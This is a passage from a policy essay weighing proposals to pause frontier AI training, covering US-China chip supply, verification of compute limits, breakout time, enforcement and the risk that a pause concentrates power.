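Holliday says the hardwired pause has been studied only for the case in which both countries want it, though an American halt might interest China in joining. If the United States and its allies stopped making training chips, China would lose most of the foreign supply it depends on. The halt would therefore slow China too, which a ban on American training would not do directly. But China would keep its old chips and its own factories, while the United States gradually lost the ability to resume. An American government in this position should store its training chips under seal rather than scrap them.

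A conditional halt gives the United States a date on which to resume. If China kept its present speed, a three-month halt would cut a seven-month lead to four months, and a six-month halt would cut it to one. The new checks that Avellar and Grunewald describe would take about a year to set up, which is longer than the lead, so China could not use them to prove before the deadline that it had joined. The two governments would have to set up the checks before anyone stopped, or accept cruder evidence, such as data centres that have been powered down. China could also wait for the American halt to expire.

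Of the three, only the conditional halt therefore limits what the United States loses if China refuses. It does so by ending the restraint, which does not address the concern of people who think any country's superintelligence would kill everyone.

### Objections and replies

**Better algorithms need fewer chips.** Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If the trend continued, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years and two after ten. A single invention can also suddenly reduce the computation needed. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

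MIRI's answer is to ban the research. Supporters of the hardwired pause can reply that researchers test algorithms on training chips, so progress would slow as those chips disappeared. Both answers have some merit, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that inspectors can check for new algorithms only on chips they already monitor. This limit is the most serious problem for any pause meant to last a decade.

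A country could hide a data centre, but it would have to divert chips from known suppliers because, according to *How to Catch a GPU*, no country can secretly build a factory for frontier chips today. Large diversions leave records and are easier to detect than small ones. *Is a pause enforceable*, a summary of the paper, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police.

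*AI breakout time* borrows an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach its goal after breaking the rules. The Iran deal was designed to keep it at about a year so that other states could react. Scher and colleagues think it could be a decade or more for AI if governments dismantled existing chips and the chip supply chain, but they decided against this so that people could keep using current AI. The hardwired pause is an attempt to get some of that safety while preserving inference.

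**Enforcement could start a war.** MIRI replies that the coalition would escalate gradually and keep the damage small, and cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how the world treats states that defy such norms. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and sabotage delayed Iran's programme without ending the conflict over it. If MIRI is right that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, a delay is not enough, so the coalition would be under pressure to use greater force.

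A pause would concentrate power. In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn 2026), critics say that a slowdown could entrench the leading laboratories just as others are trying to catch up. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that those companies could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. MIRI's plan also gives governments new powers to monitor computers and track researchers. MIRI replies that without a halt, perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence. That may well be worse, but it does not make the treaty's powers safe. The draft would at first give the United States and China control of the agreement, and other countries might reasonably want more than the chance of a seat later.

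One objection to a pause is that the world would lose the benefits of AI. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably become a long AI winter. It also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Supporters of both the treaty and the hardwired pause reply that people could keep using existing models, and MIRI would also exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

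That reply covers the benefits people already have, but not the cures and inventions they hope better models will bring. Someone who fears a permanent halt has more reason to accept Finke's fixed period than MIRI's conditions, which could take decades to meet and include no date for a decision.
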